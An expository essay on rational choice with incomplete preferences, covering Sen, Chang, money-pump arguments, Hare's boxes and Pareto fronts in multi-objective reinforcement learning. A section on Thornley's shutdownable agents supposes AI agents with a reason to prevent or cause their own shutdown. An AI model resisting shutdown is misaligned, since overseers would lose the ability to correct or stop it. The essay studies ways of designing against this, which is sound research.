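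Sen applies the same reasoning to justice. He imagines that Adam Smith would have given markets a larger role after the abolition of slavery than Mary Wollstonecraft would have liked. They could agree that slavery had to end without settling that disagreement or describing a perfectly just society.

An undominated option does not always exist. Sen proved in the 1997 paper that every finite menu contains one exactly when strict preference has no cycles, such as a being better than b, b better than c, and c better than a. Without cycles, an agent that starts with any option on the menu and keeps moving to a better one never returns to an earlier option, so on a finite menu it eventually reaches an undominated option. If there is a cycle, a menu containing only the options in it has no undominated option.

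Vector dominance and the intersection approach both give transitive rankings, so they never produce cycles. People's actual preferences may not be transitive. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) reports experimental data in which incompleteness and intransitivity appear together, whereas the main theories of choice under uncertainty give up either completeness or transitivity, but not both. *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity* (2025) studies a class of preferences that can lack both. Intransitive preferences need not contain a cycle of strict preference, but a person whose preferences do contain one could face a menu on which Sen's rule permits no option.

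### Unranked options as ties

Another of the 1997 theorems shows that an agent can imitate this kind of choice by treating every unranked pair as a tie and then accepting only optimal options. If the ministry counts A, B and C as tied, all three become optimal, but D does not because A and B still beat it. The reverse imitation doesn't always work. If only A and B are available and they are unranked, an agent that accepts only optimal options will choose neither. An agent that accepts any undominated option can't reproduce that refusal under any ranking, because every pair contains at least one undominated option.

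These ties cannot all be genuine, because A ties with B and B ties with A+, the version of A with slightly more health, but A+ is better than A. No score could reproduce both the ties and the ranking of A+ above A. Sen warns against reading the ties as the agent's real preferences. They record which options she may choose, not how good she thinks the options are.

Sen (2018), in *The importance of incompleteness*, links undominated choice to a condition proposed by Kotaro Suzumura. Roughly, a chain of "at least as good as" judgements must not lead back to its starting point if any step is a strict improvement. The ministry's ranking satisfies this condition, but the imitation does not, because it ranks A equal to B, B equal to A+, and A+ above A. An official who took the ties literally would have to choose between A+ and B on the basis of a tenth of a point of health.

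### When waiting helps

Sen calls a gap in a ranking tentative if more information or thought might close it, and assertive if it remains after reasoning has gone as far as it can. A gap can be tentative even when no facts are missing, because the agent may not have worked out what the facts it has imply. Sen points out that economists often assume people know everything that follows from what they know, which would mean that anyone who heard a mathematical puzzle immediately knew the answer.

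Suppose the ministry could run a pilot of programme B before deciding. If the pilot showed that B's health score was 7 instead of 5, B would dominate A. If it showed a score of 6, the two would still be unranked, because A would still be 0.2 ahead with weights of 60/20/20. If the staff are sure of all the scores and disagree only about how much health matters relative to education, a pilot can't help them. Waiting makes sense only if the new information could change the ranking, would arrive before the deadline, and is worth the delay.

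Economists usually assume that people who postpone a choice expect to know their preferences better later. A person who doesn't expect this gains nothing by postponing, and may even prefer a smaller menu. In *On the aversion to incomplete preferences*, Arlegi, Bourgeois-Gironde and Hualde (2020) model someone who would rather be given x alone, or y alone, than have to choose between them.

In one version of the model, the agent minds being unable to rank options only when they are undominated. A vegetarian minds being unable to rank two vegetarian dishes, but not being unable to rank chicken against turkey. Similarly, if the ministry caps participation at 40 per cent, C and D are both ruled out, and the staff can leave them unranked.

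In his 2016 lecture, Sen returned to Buridan's ass, this time supposing that one haystack was probably larger or more luscious but the donkey couldn't tell which. His advice was the same. He added that recommending more research to someone who has to decide now is an evasion. Waiting is also an option, and for the donkey it is the worst one.

### Could one option be better after all?

On the epistemic view, one of the ministry's programmes is better or they are exactly equal, and the pair looks unranked only because we don't know which is true. Chang (2017) objects in *Hard Choices* that a person is her own authority on some comparisons. In her version of the small-improvement argument, neither a lemon sorbet nor an apple pie tastes better to you, even after whipped cream has improved the pie. If you worry that the improvement is too small to notice, you can add more cream. You don't seem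 to have missed any fact about your own taste.

Some such choices are serious. Chang also imagines a patient who must choose between a week of severe pain and a year of moderate headaches, and who is the authority on which is worse for her. In other cases, Chang says, we need only be confident enough to act, and the confidence required depends on the stakes. Someone who is fairly sure she turned off the kitchen lights can go to work, but she needs to be much surer that she hasn't left her baby in the car.

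These examples make it hard to believe that ignorance explains every unranked pair. They are less helpful for the ministry, because no official is an authority on how much health matters in the way a diner is on how a pie tastes. Chang extrapolates from desserts to harder cases, and an opponent can accept her claims about desserts but reject the extrapolation.

The dispute affects what the ministry should do. If it thinks that one admissible weighting is correct and that all of them are equally likely to be, it can average over them. The average weights are a third each, so A and B tie ahead of C, and if A+ were available the ministry would have to choose it over B. A ministry that regards the gap as assertive may choose either. To justify averaging, though, the staff would also need a reason to treat the weightings as equally likely.

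### Rules for the final choice

Bales, Cohen and Handfield argue in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences* that orthodox decision theory gives no advice to people who cannot rank their options, because it counts such people as irrational. They argue for revising the theory. Several rules for choosing without a complete ranking already exist, and they give different advice.

The simplest method is to pick arbitrarily, perhaps by drawing lots. Lobbying cannot sway a fair draw, and the groups that would benefit from different programmes get an equal chance. But drawing from the whole undominated set can be a poor method. Suppose three options score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (6, 6) on two dimensions. All three are undominated, and an even draw has an expected score of 5.33 under every weighting. The (6, 6) option scores 6 under every weighting, so an agent that evaluates lotteries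 by their expected scores should choose it over the draw. The ministry doesn't have this problem with A, B and C, since none of them beats an even draw between the three under every admissible weighting.

Another rule is to keep the status quo. In *Knightian decision theory. Part I* (2002, first circulated in 1986), Bewley considers people who can't assign precise probabilities to events. Such a person has a set of probability distributions, and prefers one gamble to another only if its expected value is higher under all of them. This resembles the intersection approach, with probabilities in place of weights. Bewley also assumes that the person stays with the status quo unless she prefers an alternative to it, an assumption he calls inertia.

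Under this rule, a ministry running D would switch to A or B. One running A would switch to A+ but not to B, and one running C would keep it. Bewley argues that inertia is consistent with rationality but not required by it, and that without inertia all choices between unranked options would be arbitrary. He also shows that inertia prevents some costly sequences of trades. The drawback is that two ministries with the same values and options may run different programmes indefinitely because they started with different ones.

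It isn't always clear what the status quo is, either. Bewley notes this difficulty for someone who plans her whole life at the outset, and he offers three versions of the inertia rule. In one, the status quo is whatever she had planned before the arrival of an option to which she had assigned zero probability. A new ministry with no programme yet would prefer any of the three programmes to nothing, so the inertia rule would not help it choose among them.

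The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed a stricter test in his 1986 book *Hard Choices*. As Jitendranath's *Optimization and Beyond* (2024) describes it, the agent has several permissible ways of scoring the options and may also use any weighted combination of them. She should choose only an option that comes first under at least one of these scores. Computer scientists use a similar distinction. *Efficient Inference and Computation of Optimal Alternatives for Preference Languages* (2024) distinguishes undominated options from "possibly optimal" ones, which are optimal in at least one model compatible with what is known.

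A, B and C all pass Levi's test, because each has the highest score at one corner of the triangle of admissible weights. Suppose there were also a compromise programme, M, with 5.8 for health, 5.8 for education and 4 for participation. M beats A if education has more than one and a half times the weight of health, and it beats B if health has more than one and a half times the weight of education. M is therefore undominated, so Sen would not exclude it. Levi would, because either A or B scores higher than M at every admissible weighting. Levi also discusses agents who then apply a secondary criterion, such as choosing the option whose lowest score across the admissible weightings is highest. The lowest scores are 4.8 for A, 4.8 for B and 3.4 for C, so this criterion would exclude C and leave A and B tied.

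Minimax regret, which the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, is also based on the worst case, but measures it relative to the other available options. An option's regret under a given weighting is the gap between its score and the highest score on the menu. The agent chooses the option whose largest regret is smallest. As with the intersection approach, the agent only needs to check the corners of the set of weights.

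| Programme | 60/20/20 | 20/60/20 | 20/20/60 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| B | 0.8 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| C | 2.6 | 2.2 | 0 | 2.6 |
| D | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.4 | 2.4 |

The rule eliminates C and leaves A and B tied. D's largest regret is smaller than C's, even though D is dominated and C is not, so the rule is better suited to choosing among the undominated options than to ranking the whole list.

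The rule also treats a point of regret as counting equally under every weighting, a judgement the staff never agreed to. A citizen who cares most about participation may not see why her one-point loss under A should count for less than the 2.6 points somebody else would lose under C.

An option's regret also depends on which other options are available. If M joins A, B and C, its largest regret is 1.08, so A and B still tie for first place. If the ministry then discovers that C is illegal, the largest regret falls to 0.8 for A and B and to 0.56 for M, so M becomes the choice, although Levi would not allow it. Removing C changes the decision even though the ministry would not have chosen C.

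Bardier, Dong-Xuan and Nguyen (2024), in *Hoping for the best while preparing for the worst in the face of uncertainty*, propose a ranking that is still incomplete but ranks more pairs of options. They prefer one uncertain prospect to another if both its best case and its worst case are better, with each case calculated over a set of probability distributions. If we replace probabilities with weights, A and B each have a best score of 6.0 and a worst of 4.8, while C has a best of 5.8 and a worst of 3.4, so both beat C without any limit on participation. The drawback is that the ranking doesn't depend on which weighting produces each score, so A ranks above C even though C scores one point higher at 20/20/60.

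None of these calculations favours A over B or B over A. The two programmes have the same scores, but with health and education swapped, and the limits on the weights treat those two dimensions alike. Unless the ministry is already running one of the programmes, it still has to pick one arbitrarily or find some other kind of reason.

### Parity and commitment

Chang thinks that picking is the wrong response to a hard choice. If two options are equally good, a rational agent can toss a coin. If they cannot be compared, she can only "plump" for one, which Chang does not regard as an exercise of reason. But people choose careers and places to live as rational agents, so Chang concludes that the options in such cases are comparable and are "on a par". The difference between a sorbet and a pie, for example, has a size, since they clearly differ more in taste than two spoonfuls of the same sorbet,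 but it does not favour either.

Chang (2012), in *Are Hard Choices Cases of Incomparability?*, argues that a choice is justified only by some comparative relation between the options, which puts her at odds with Sen. In *Hard Choices* she accepts that it is rational to choose an option that is not worse than the alternative, but only if "not worse" is a conclusion of practical reason, rather than merely a sign that no conclusion has been reached.

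Sen can reply that his "not worse" is such a conclusion. The ministry has compared A and B under every admissible weighting and found that each is ahead under some of them, which is a definite result that the staff could check.

In Chang's view, a rational agent choosing between options on a par can commit herself to one of the considerations at stake, which gives her a reason she did not have before. The person who could be a lawyer or a clarinettist can make herself someone for whom music matters more. Commitment can create such a reason only between options on a par, so it cannot justify choosing D over A. Chang has also extended the idea of parity to AI systems.

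Commitment faces an objection similar to one that Chang herself raises against Joseph Raz. Raz holds that if a pear and a banana are incomparable, wanting the pear can make it rational to choose the pear. Chang replies that if the desire was already relevant to the choice, Raz counts it twice, and if it wasn't, he has replaced the choice with a different one. A critic could ask whether a commitment also changes the choice instead of resolving it. A defender might answer that the would-be clarinettist is indeed changing what matters to her. That answer is plausible for a person deciding how to live, but less so for a ministry, whose commitment to education would also apply to citizens who never made it.

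### Picking between grave alternatives

Jitendranath makes the most direct recent attack on Sen's rule. He defines a hard choice as one in which no option is rationally justified. In his main example, from William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, a Nazi guard tells Sophie that one of her two children will live and that she must choose which. Neither option is better, so both are undominated. Sen's rule therefore implies that she has a justified choice, but Jitendranath thinks this is a hard choice if any choice is.

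He supports the example with a proof. He assumes that hard choices exist. He also assumes that adding an option to a menu never creates a hard choice if the agent already had a justified choice and can justify a choice between the new option and anything she might have chosen before. For example, a doctor who has diagnosed tuberculosis, and who can justify a choice between tuberculosis and COVID-19, does not face a hard choice when a nurse suggests COVID-19. But under Sen's rule no pair is a hard choice, since every pair contains an undominated option. An agent can therefore build any finite menu one option at a time without facing a hard choice, which contradicts the first assumption.

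The proof is valid but adds little to the example. If strict preference has no cycles, Sen's theorem already guarantees an undominated option on every finite menu. His rule therefore excludes hard choices in this sense without any assumption about adding options. Whether Sophie has a justified choice remains in dispute.

Saying that she is "justified" in naming a child could mean that doing so is not irrational, or that she has a reason to name this child and not the other. Sen claims only the first, and he says explicitly that reasoning alone cannot guide the choice between undominated options. In the novel, the guard threatens to kill both children if she refuses, so she has a reason to name one. Someone might still think that she should refuse to take any part in the killing. In that case, the ranking has left out something that matters, and refusal may be undominated too.

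Jitendranath also argues that once Buridan's ass takes the harm of starving into account, it has grounds for treating the haystacks as equally good, so either is optimal and Sen's rule is unnecessary. This does not follow, because the harm of starving only gives the donkey a reason to prefer each haystack to starvation. Similarly, if the ministry's budget lapses at the end of the year, both A and B are better than losing the money. If that made them equally good, A+ would have to be better than B, and the deadline gives the staff no reason to think so.

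He is more convincing when he says that an agent who can close a gap in the ranking by investigating further should do so before treating the options as equal. His example is a doctor early in the COVID-19 pandemic who is considering a combination of drugs that includes chloroquine. The evidence of benefit is inconclusive, and there are some reports of fatal heart problems. The doctor cannot rank prescribing the combination against not prescribing it, and doesn't know what harm either choice would do. More trials could help, but a patient may need a decision before the results arrive.

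More surprisingly, Jitendranath would allow a choice when the options form a cycle. If a is better than b, b better than c, and c better than a, he would let the agent treat all three as tied and choose any of them. He would therefore allow a choice when a better option is available, but not in Sophie's choice, where neither option is better. His argument uses a principle he calls κ (kappa), which says that if x is a permissible choice from a menu, and y is a permissible choice from the pair x and y, then y is also permissible when added to that menu. Sen cannot accept κ, because it would permit A from a menu of A, A+ and B even though A+ is better than A. This follows because B is permissible from a menu of A+ and B, and A is permissible from the pair A and B. Jitendranath avoids that result only because he denies that the choice between A and B has a justified answer.

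Picking between grave alternatives is arbitrary in one respect, because the agent has no reason to prefer the chosen option to the other undominated ones. A score would stop the choice from looking arbitrary, but would not necessarily give the agent a reason for it. If a formula put one of Sophie's children a tenth of a point ahead of the other, she would have an optimal option but no better reason to choose that child.

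## Can a series of acceptable choices end badly?

A ministry that switches between unranked programmes can make itself worse off. For example, it could switch from A+ to B and then from B to A, which is the same as A+ but with slightly less health. Philosophers call this kind of sequence a money pump, because someone who controlled the offers could keep the difference.

### Forced and permitted losses

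The best-known money pumps exploit cyclic preferences. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) imagines a job candidate who prefers a full professorship at $5,000 to an associate professorship at $5,500, the associate post to an assistant professorship at $6,000, and the assistant post to the full professorship. A corrupt dean charges her $20 for each swap. After three swaps she has her original contract back and is $60 poorer. Because she prefers the new contract each time, she has to accept it if she considers only the current offer. Gustafsson calls a pump forcing if rationality requires the agent to go along with it at every step.

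The ministry's pump allows the loss but does not force it, because the ministry could refuse either switch without acting against its ranking. Someone trying to profit from the ministry might only end up giving it B in exchange for A+. Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, proves that when no chance is involved, no pump can force a loss on a short-sighted agent whose ranking satisfies Suzumura's condition, as the ministry's does. But the loss can still happen. If the ministry tossed a fair coin at each switch, it would end up with A a quarter of the time.

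Such a loss counts against the ranking only if the ministry knew about both offers from the start. If the second offer was a surprise, we can blame the loss on ignorance, which can also hurt a ministry that uses a fixed score.

A ministry that knows what offers are coming can still end up worse off if it plans badly. A short-sighted ministry treats each switch as if it were the last. What Gustafsson calls a naive planner considers every possible outcome and aims for an acceptable one, but doesn't check whether it will stick to the plan. It might give up A+ intending to get B, then find A acceptable too. A foresighted ministry reasons backwards from the second switch, where it might choose either A or B. Giving up A+ could therefore leave it with A, which is worse, or B, which is no better, so it keeps A+.

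### A pump for cautious planners

Gustafsson argues that rationality requires this caution. If the ministry makes both switches, it has made a mistake. The mistake can't be the second switch, because A and B are unranked and A+ is no longer available, so it must be the first. And the first switch is a mistake even if the second never follows, because a later choice can't change whether an earlier one was rational.

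He then builds a pump that exploits this caution. Suppose a cut lowers a programme's health score by a tenth of a point, and A and B remain unranked with or without cuts. The ministry has A and knows it will receive up to four offers.

| Offer | If the ministry accepts | If it refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A with one cut | It gets offer 2 |
| 2 | A with two cuts | It gets offer 3 |
| 3 | B | It gets offer 4 |
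| 4 | B with one cut | It keeps A |

At the fourth offer, the ministry might choose either option. Refusing the third offer therefore risks a cut version of B, with no chance of anything better than B, so a cautious ministry would accept B. The second offer is then effectively a choice between B and A with two cuts, and again the ministry might choose either. Refusing the first offer therefore risks A with two cuts, with no chance of anything better than A with one cut. So the ministry accepts the first offer and ends up with A with one cut, when it could have kept A by refusing every offer.

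This pump forces the loss only on a ministry that plans ahead. A short-sighted ministry would refuse the first two offers because a cut version of A is plainly worse than A. It might still refuse B and then accept B with a cut, but it could never end up with a cut version of the programme it started with.

Gustafsson lists ten assumptions behind the argument. These do most of the work:

- Only the options that an agent can still reach matter to whether its choice is rational.
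- Whether a choice is rational does not depend on what the agent actually does later.
- If a sequence of choices is irrational, and the agent's beliefs and preferences are not, then at least one choice in the sequence is irrational.
- If two options are unranked and stay unranked after a small worsening of one, they also stay unranked after some small worsening of the other.
- If preferences would force an agent to act irrationally in any possible situation, they are irrational in every situation, however unlikely the pump.

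The last assumption means Gustafsson doesn't have to show that anyone will ever make the ministry four such offers. It also makes his conclusion a claim about what rationality requires, rather than a prediction that agents with incomplete rankings will lose money.

### Refusing anything worse than what was given up

Some AI-safety researchers have claimed more than Gustafsson does, citing "coherence theorems" which supposedly show that any agent that does not maximise the expected value of a single score is liable to make itself worse off. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, examined the theorems they cite and found that none shows this. The best known, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, shows that an agent's preferences fit such a score exactly when they satisfy four axioms, including completeness, but it does not address losses. Another, the complete class theorem,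 does concern strategies that leave an agent worse off, but it assumes completeness.

That leaves the money pumps, and Thornley proposes a simple rule that defeats them: a chooser should never take an option worse than one it turned down earlier. A ministry that has given up A+ for B may keep B or go back to A+, but it may not take A. In the four-offer pump, a ministry that has refused B will not accept B with a cut, so refusing the third offer is safe. It can't accept A with two cuts either, because it has already refused A with one. A ministry that refuses the first offer will therefore end up with A or B, neither of which is worse than anything it gave up.

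The rule would be less attractive if it sometimes made an agent choose the worse of two available options. Thornley shows that this can't happen if strict preference is transitive and the agent knows the offers and reasons backwards. Suppose the rule excludes one option because it is worse than something the agent gave up, and the only other option is worse still. By transitivity, both are worse than what the agent gave up, so an agent that knew the offers and reasoned backwards would not have put itself in that position.

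Petersen develops a similar rule for whole plans. The agent may follow any currently acceptable plan that was not worse, at an earlier stage, than another currently acceptable plan. He proves that this rule avoids both forced and permitted losses. The proof also covers chance events, including those whose probability depends on what the agent plans to do afterwards.

Gustafsson anticipates this kind of reply. He agrees that his argument fails if rationality requires agents to stick to a plan whenever they have no preference for departing from it, but he denies that it does. At the fourth offer, the ministry's only reason to avoid the cut version of B was that it could have had B itself. That reason no longer applies because B is gone, and he regards the lost opportunity as a sunk cost.

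This is a good objection to treating the rule as a requirement of rationality, but a ministry can follow the rule even if rationality doesn't require it. The rule only decides between options that the ranking leaves open, so following it never makes the ministry choose an option that is worse by its own standards. Gustafsson has to say that it would be irrational for a ministry to give up A+ for B if A might be on offer later, even if the ministry were certain to follow the rule. He admits this may seem puzzling. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, draw on Thornley's and Petersen's work to argue that an agent can be rational without maximising expected utility.

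The rule requires the ministry to remember which options it has given up. A new minister who inherits B, and has never heard of A+, could switch to A without knowingly breaking the rule. The rule can also fail when an option is unexpectedly removed. Suppose the ministry has given up A+ for B, and a court then bans B, leaving only A and D. Both are worse than A+, so the rule excludes both, and the ministry has to set it aside and choose A because A is better than D.

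### Does the ranking become complete?

Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents*, argue that agents with incomplete rankings also miss gains, and that they can avoid this by completing their rankings. They imagine themselves sharing a pizza, with each able to veto any change of topping. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but Wentworth ranks anchovy below both toppings and Lorell ranks it above both. Wentworth therefore vetoes a change from mushroom to anchovy, and Lorell vetoes one from anchovy to pepperoni. Their vetoes block a route from mushroom to pepperoni through anchovy, even though both want pepperoni more than mushroom.

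They can do better by signing a contract in advance. John gives up his veto with some probability, and David gives up his with another. They choose the probabilities to keep the chance of anchovy the same, so the contract only shifts some probability from mushroom to pepperoni. Wentworth and Lorell argue that a similar contract is possible whenever one option is better than another and a third is unranked against both. In the ministry's case, A+ is better than A, and B is unranked against both.

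Suppose the ministry is equally likely to end up running A or B. If it has A, it can switch to B, and if it has B, it can switch to A+. It has four possible plans.

| Plan | Result if it has A | Result if it has B | Order the plan fits, best first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse both switches | A | B | None |
| Accept both | B | A+ | A+, B, A |
| Accept only the switch to B | B | B | B, A+, A |
| Accept only the switch to A+ | A | A+ | A+, A, B |

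Refusing both gives an even chance of A or B, while accepting both gives an even chance of A+ or B, which is better under every weighting that gives health any weight. The last three plans are unranked against one another. A ministry that plans ahead should therefore rule out refusing both, which is the only plan that doesn't fit a complete ranking of the three programmes. It may choose any of the other three plans, and whichever it chooses, it will act as though it had such a ranking.

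The example supports Wentworth and Lorell's conclusion about behaviour, but it doesn't show that the ministry needs a contract. Their pizza buyers accept a change only if it is an improvement, which is a version of Bewley's inertia rule. Inertia stops the ministry from going from A+ to B to A, but also from A to B to A+. A ministry that followed Petersen's rule would compare whole plans and would never refuse both switches. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge a tension in their model, since the buyers think ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade. They suggest that the model could still describe a system whose preferences were set in advance by a designer or by evolution.

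In a discussion of Petersen's post, Wentworth objected that an agent using the rule in effect completes its ranking at the start, because once it picks a plan, it acts as if it had a complete ranking that fits the plan. Petersen replied that the agent might pick a different plan if it faced the same options again, so one run of choices doesn't reveal a preference. Once we know the plan, we can predict the agent's choices as Wentworth describes, but Petersen is right that we can't tell from one run which plan it will pick next time. Someone who sees several runs may therefore find the agent confusing. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, prove that a person forced to choose between options she can't compare will look irrational to an AI system learning from her, because she may reverse her choice.

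When an agent meets offers it did not foresee, its past choices can determine which of two unranked options it must take. Suppose the ministry gave up A+ for B and then unexpectedly gets an offer of A. The rule now requires it to keep B, although A and B are unranked. Petersen shows that this effect is limited, at least without chance events. If the unforeseen choices involve no new options, the rule adds no restrictions. Even with new options, the agent can still choose freely among unranked options as long as none of them is worse than any other option it has faced.

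He proves a stronger limit for rankings that divide options into separate classes, with every pair ranked inside a class and no pair ranked across classes. However long the history, the agent can always choose freely between the best options of the different classes. This result doesn't apply to the ministry's original list, which can't be divided this way because A and B each rank above D but are unranked against each other. Many dominance rankings have the same structure.

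In practice, small switching costs may solve more of the problem than Petersen's limits suggest. Without them, the rule lets the ministry alternate between A+ and B forever. If each switch costs a little, a ministry that moves from A+ to B and back ends up with A+ minus the cost of two switches, which is worse than the A+ it gave up. After the first switch, it therefore has to stay with B until somebody improves on A+.

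This seems harmless if the ministry could have chosen either programme. It is more troubling if someone else controls the order of the offers. An official who wants to keep B and prevent a later switch to A could arrange for A+ to be available for one day. If the ministry does not take A+ that day, as its ranking permits, the rule will exclude A from then on. The ministry could guard against this by counting only the offers it had a fair chance to consider, but it would then have to decide which those were.

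### A bonus in an unknown box

Whether accepting both switches is better than refusing both depends on a disputed step. If the ministry turns out to have A, accepting both leads to B and refusing both leads to A, and these are unranked. If it turns out to have B, accepting both leads to A+ and refusing both leads to B, which are also unranked. Accepting both is better only as long as the ministry doesn't know which programme it will have.

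The philosopher Caspar Hare isolated this problem in his 2010 paper *Take the Sugar*. In a version adapted for the ministry, a fair coin toss determines which of two sealed boxes contains A and which contains B. Someone then adds a tenth of a point of health to whatever is in the left box.

| Coin | Left box | Right box |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | A with the bonus | B |
| Tails | B with the bonus | A |

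With weights of 50/30/20, the left box has an expected score of 5.65 and the right box 5.6. Under any weighting, the left box leads by a tenth of the weight on health, so every admissible weighting that gives health some weight favours it. But the ministry also knows that it would find two unranked programmes if it opened the boxes, whichever way the coin had landed.

Two plausible principles conflict here. The first, which Hare calls prospectism, applies the intersection approach to expected scores and so requires the ministry to take the left box. The second allows the ministry to take either box, because the ministry is certain that neither will turn out to contain a better programme than the other. Bales, Cohen and Handfield, who want decision theory to accommodate incomplete preferences, reject prospectism and defend a principle of the second kind.

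The case for the second principle is that it seems odd to insist on the left box when a fully informed adviser with the same values would see no reason to. The case for the first is that both boxes give the same chances of A and B, and the left one adds something good in either case. The adviser knows more than the ministry, but she isn't answering the ministry's question, which is what to do without knowing where A is.

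Repeating the choice strengthens the case for the bonus. Suppose the ministry faces 10,000 such pairs of boxes, with a separate coin toss for each, and can add up the scores. If each dimension gets at least 20 per cent of the weight, there is about a 99 per cent chance that always taking the left box gives a higher total than always taking the right one under every admissible weighting. The exception is when heads and tails are unusually unbalanced. A ministry that ignored the bonus each time would almost certainly end up with a worse total, although each of its choices was acceptable under the second principle. This argument is less persuasive for someone who will face only one such choice, or whose results cannot be added together.

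The disagreement also affects Wentworth and Lorell's argument. Their contract is an improvement only in expectation, so someone who rejects prospectism can refuse to sign it. But she will then also pass up bonuses like Hare's. Someone following Petersen's rule, which compares plans by their expected scores, would take the left box.

### Agents trained to have no preference

Thornley has a practical reason to defend incomplete preferences. He wants to design AI agents that have no preference about when they are shut down, and so no reason to prevent or cause it, but still have preferences about what they achieve in the time they have. In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (2024), he and his co-authors trained simple agents to move around small grids and collect coins of different values. Each run ended after a set number of moves unless the agent pressed a button that gave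 it more, so the agent chose both whether the run was short or long and which coins to collect.

An ordinary reward for collecting coins would teach the agent to prefer the length that offers more of them. The researchers instead rewarded it for the share it collected of the maximum value available in a run of that length. They then discounted the reward according to how often the agent had already chosen that length in the same batch of runs. With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that had made ten short runs and no long ones would earn only about 35 per cent as much for another short run as for an equally good long one. The agent couldn't tell what it had done in earlier runs, so its best policy was to choose each length with equal probability and collect as much as possible either way.

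The paper measures usefulness by the expected share of the available coin value that an agent collects. It measures neutrality by the entropy of the agent's choice between lengths. With two lengths, the entropy is 0 if the agent always chooses the same one, about 0.47 if it splits its choices 90/10, and 1 if it chooses each half the time. Agents trained with the new reward learned to score well on both measures, while agents trained with an ordinary reward were useful but far from neutral.

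An indifferent agent might also choose at random, so the small-improvement test is needed to tell the two cases apart. If a coin is added that only a long run can reach, an indifferent agent would start to choose the long run. Under this reward rule, the agent has no reason to choose long runs more often, because its success is measured against the coins available at each length.

The experiment shows that an agent trained on a single-number reward can behave as if some outcomes were unranked and still pursue its goals competently. Because that reward is itself a score, the experiment doesn't show that an agent can learn without one. It also doesn't test whether the agent can avoid a money pump. An agent that chose at random at every step and remembered nothing would end up with A a quarter of the time, like the coin-tossing ministry. To avoid that, it would need a rule like Thornley's and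 a record of what it had given up.

In a later paper, *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), Thornley proves that an agent with preferences only between runs of the same length will, under some further conditions, maximise expected utility while ignoring how its actions change the probability of each length. Such an agent uses a score for nearly everything and lacks preferences only between runs of different lengths. The ministry's ranking is much less complete, because it often leaves open whether more health is worth less education.

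## How do AI systems with several objectives get from a Pareto front to an action?

Thornley's agents learned from a single-number reward. Other researchers give an agent a separate reward for each objective and compute a Pareto front, the set of options that no available option beats by vector dominance. The front usually contains many options, so someone still has to choose one, and the methods differ mainly in who chooses and when.

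### From rewards to a front

In reinforcement learning, a system receives a reward after each action and learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is usually one number, but in multi-objective reinforcement learning it is a vector with one number per objective. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a reservoir whose operators want to generate electricity, supply farmers with water and avoid floods.

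Suppose an agent controls the dam's gates and only electricity and irrigation matter. In this field, a policy is a rule that determines what the agent does in each situation. The value of a policy is the total reward it brings over time, with later rewards counting for less. If each day counts for 90 per cent as much as the day before, a reward of 1 every day is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10.

| Policy | Daily reward (electricity, irrigation) | Value |
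|---|---|---|
| Electricity first | (1, 0) | (10, 0) |
| Irrigation first | (0, 1) | (0, 10) |
| Steady release | (0.4, 0.4) | (4, 4) |
| Late release | (0.3, 0.2) | (3, 2) |

The agent does not know these values at first, so it estimates them by trying out policies, often in a simulation, and averaging the results for each objective separately. It can then discard late release, because steady release beats it on both objectives. The other three policies form the front. A single reward would have ranked all four, but as Hayes and colleagues point out, a vector gives only a partial ordering until someone adds information about priorities.

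A designer who knows something about the eventual user may be able to keep fewer policies. A coverage set contains at least one best policy for every scoring formula the user might have. If the formula is sure to be a weighted sum, the electricity and irrigation policies are enough, and together they form a convex coverage set. *SURF* (2026) describes optimistic linear support, a standard method for finding such a set. The method solves a series of single-reward problems, choosing the weights for each as it goes. For the reservoir, it would start by putting all the weight on electricity, then all of it on irrigation. The two resulting policies tie at weights of 50/50, where a third policy could improve on them most. The method tries those weights, finds no policy that scores above 5, and stops.

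### What weighted sums miss

Like the ministry's compromise programme M, steady release is undominated, but no weighted sum selects it. It scores 4 whatever the weights are. If electricity has weight w, the other two policies score 10w and 10(1 − w), and one of those is always at least 5. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) explains this geometrically. Maximising a weighted sum is like moving a flat surface towards the set of attainable values until it touches, so it cannot reach a point in a hollow, which is where steady release lies.

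This matters less if the agent may choose at random. Tossing a coin between the electricity and irrigation policies gives (5, 5) on average, which beats (4, 4). In general, if no set of non-negative weights puts a policy first, some random mixture of the other policies beats it on average in every objective. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) concludes that computing the whole Pareto front is often unnecessary, and that a convex coverage set is enough in many cases.

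But the coin toss produces either (10, 0) or (0, 10), never (5, 5). Suppose the operators judge a result by whichever objective does worse, because they need both electricity and food.

| How the operators score the policies | Coin toss | Steady release |
|---|---|---|
| Equally weighted sum | 5 | 4 |
| Worse objective, after averaging over runs | 5 | 4 |
| Worse objective in each run, then averaged | 0 | 4 |

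The last two rows use the same formula and differ only in when the operators apply it. Hayes and colleagues recommend averaging first when the user cares about results over many runs, like a commuter whose employer lets her be late on some days if she is early on others. They recommend scoring each run first when the user depends on a single outcome, like a patient choosing a treatment. They would also rule out a random policy that might empty the reservoir onto a town, however good its average result.

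An agent that acts repeatedly can sometimes get the benefit of a mixture without leaving the outcome to chance. If it alternates daily between the electricity and irrigation policies, starting with electricity, the value is about (5.3, 4.7), which beats steady release in every run. The agent has to remember which policy it used last, so it can't decide from the water level alone. Alternating fails if crops need water every day or if the agent gets to choose only once.

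Even where random mixtures are acceptable, an operator who wants a particular one, such as (7, 3), cannot get it by adjusting the weights in a weighted sum. With weights of 50/50, every mixture of the electricity and irrigation policies scores 5. At 51/49 the agent always chooses electricity, and at 49/51 it always chooses irrigation.

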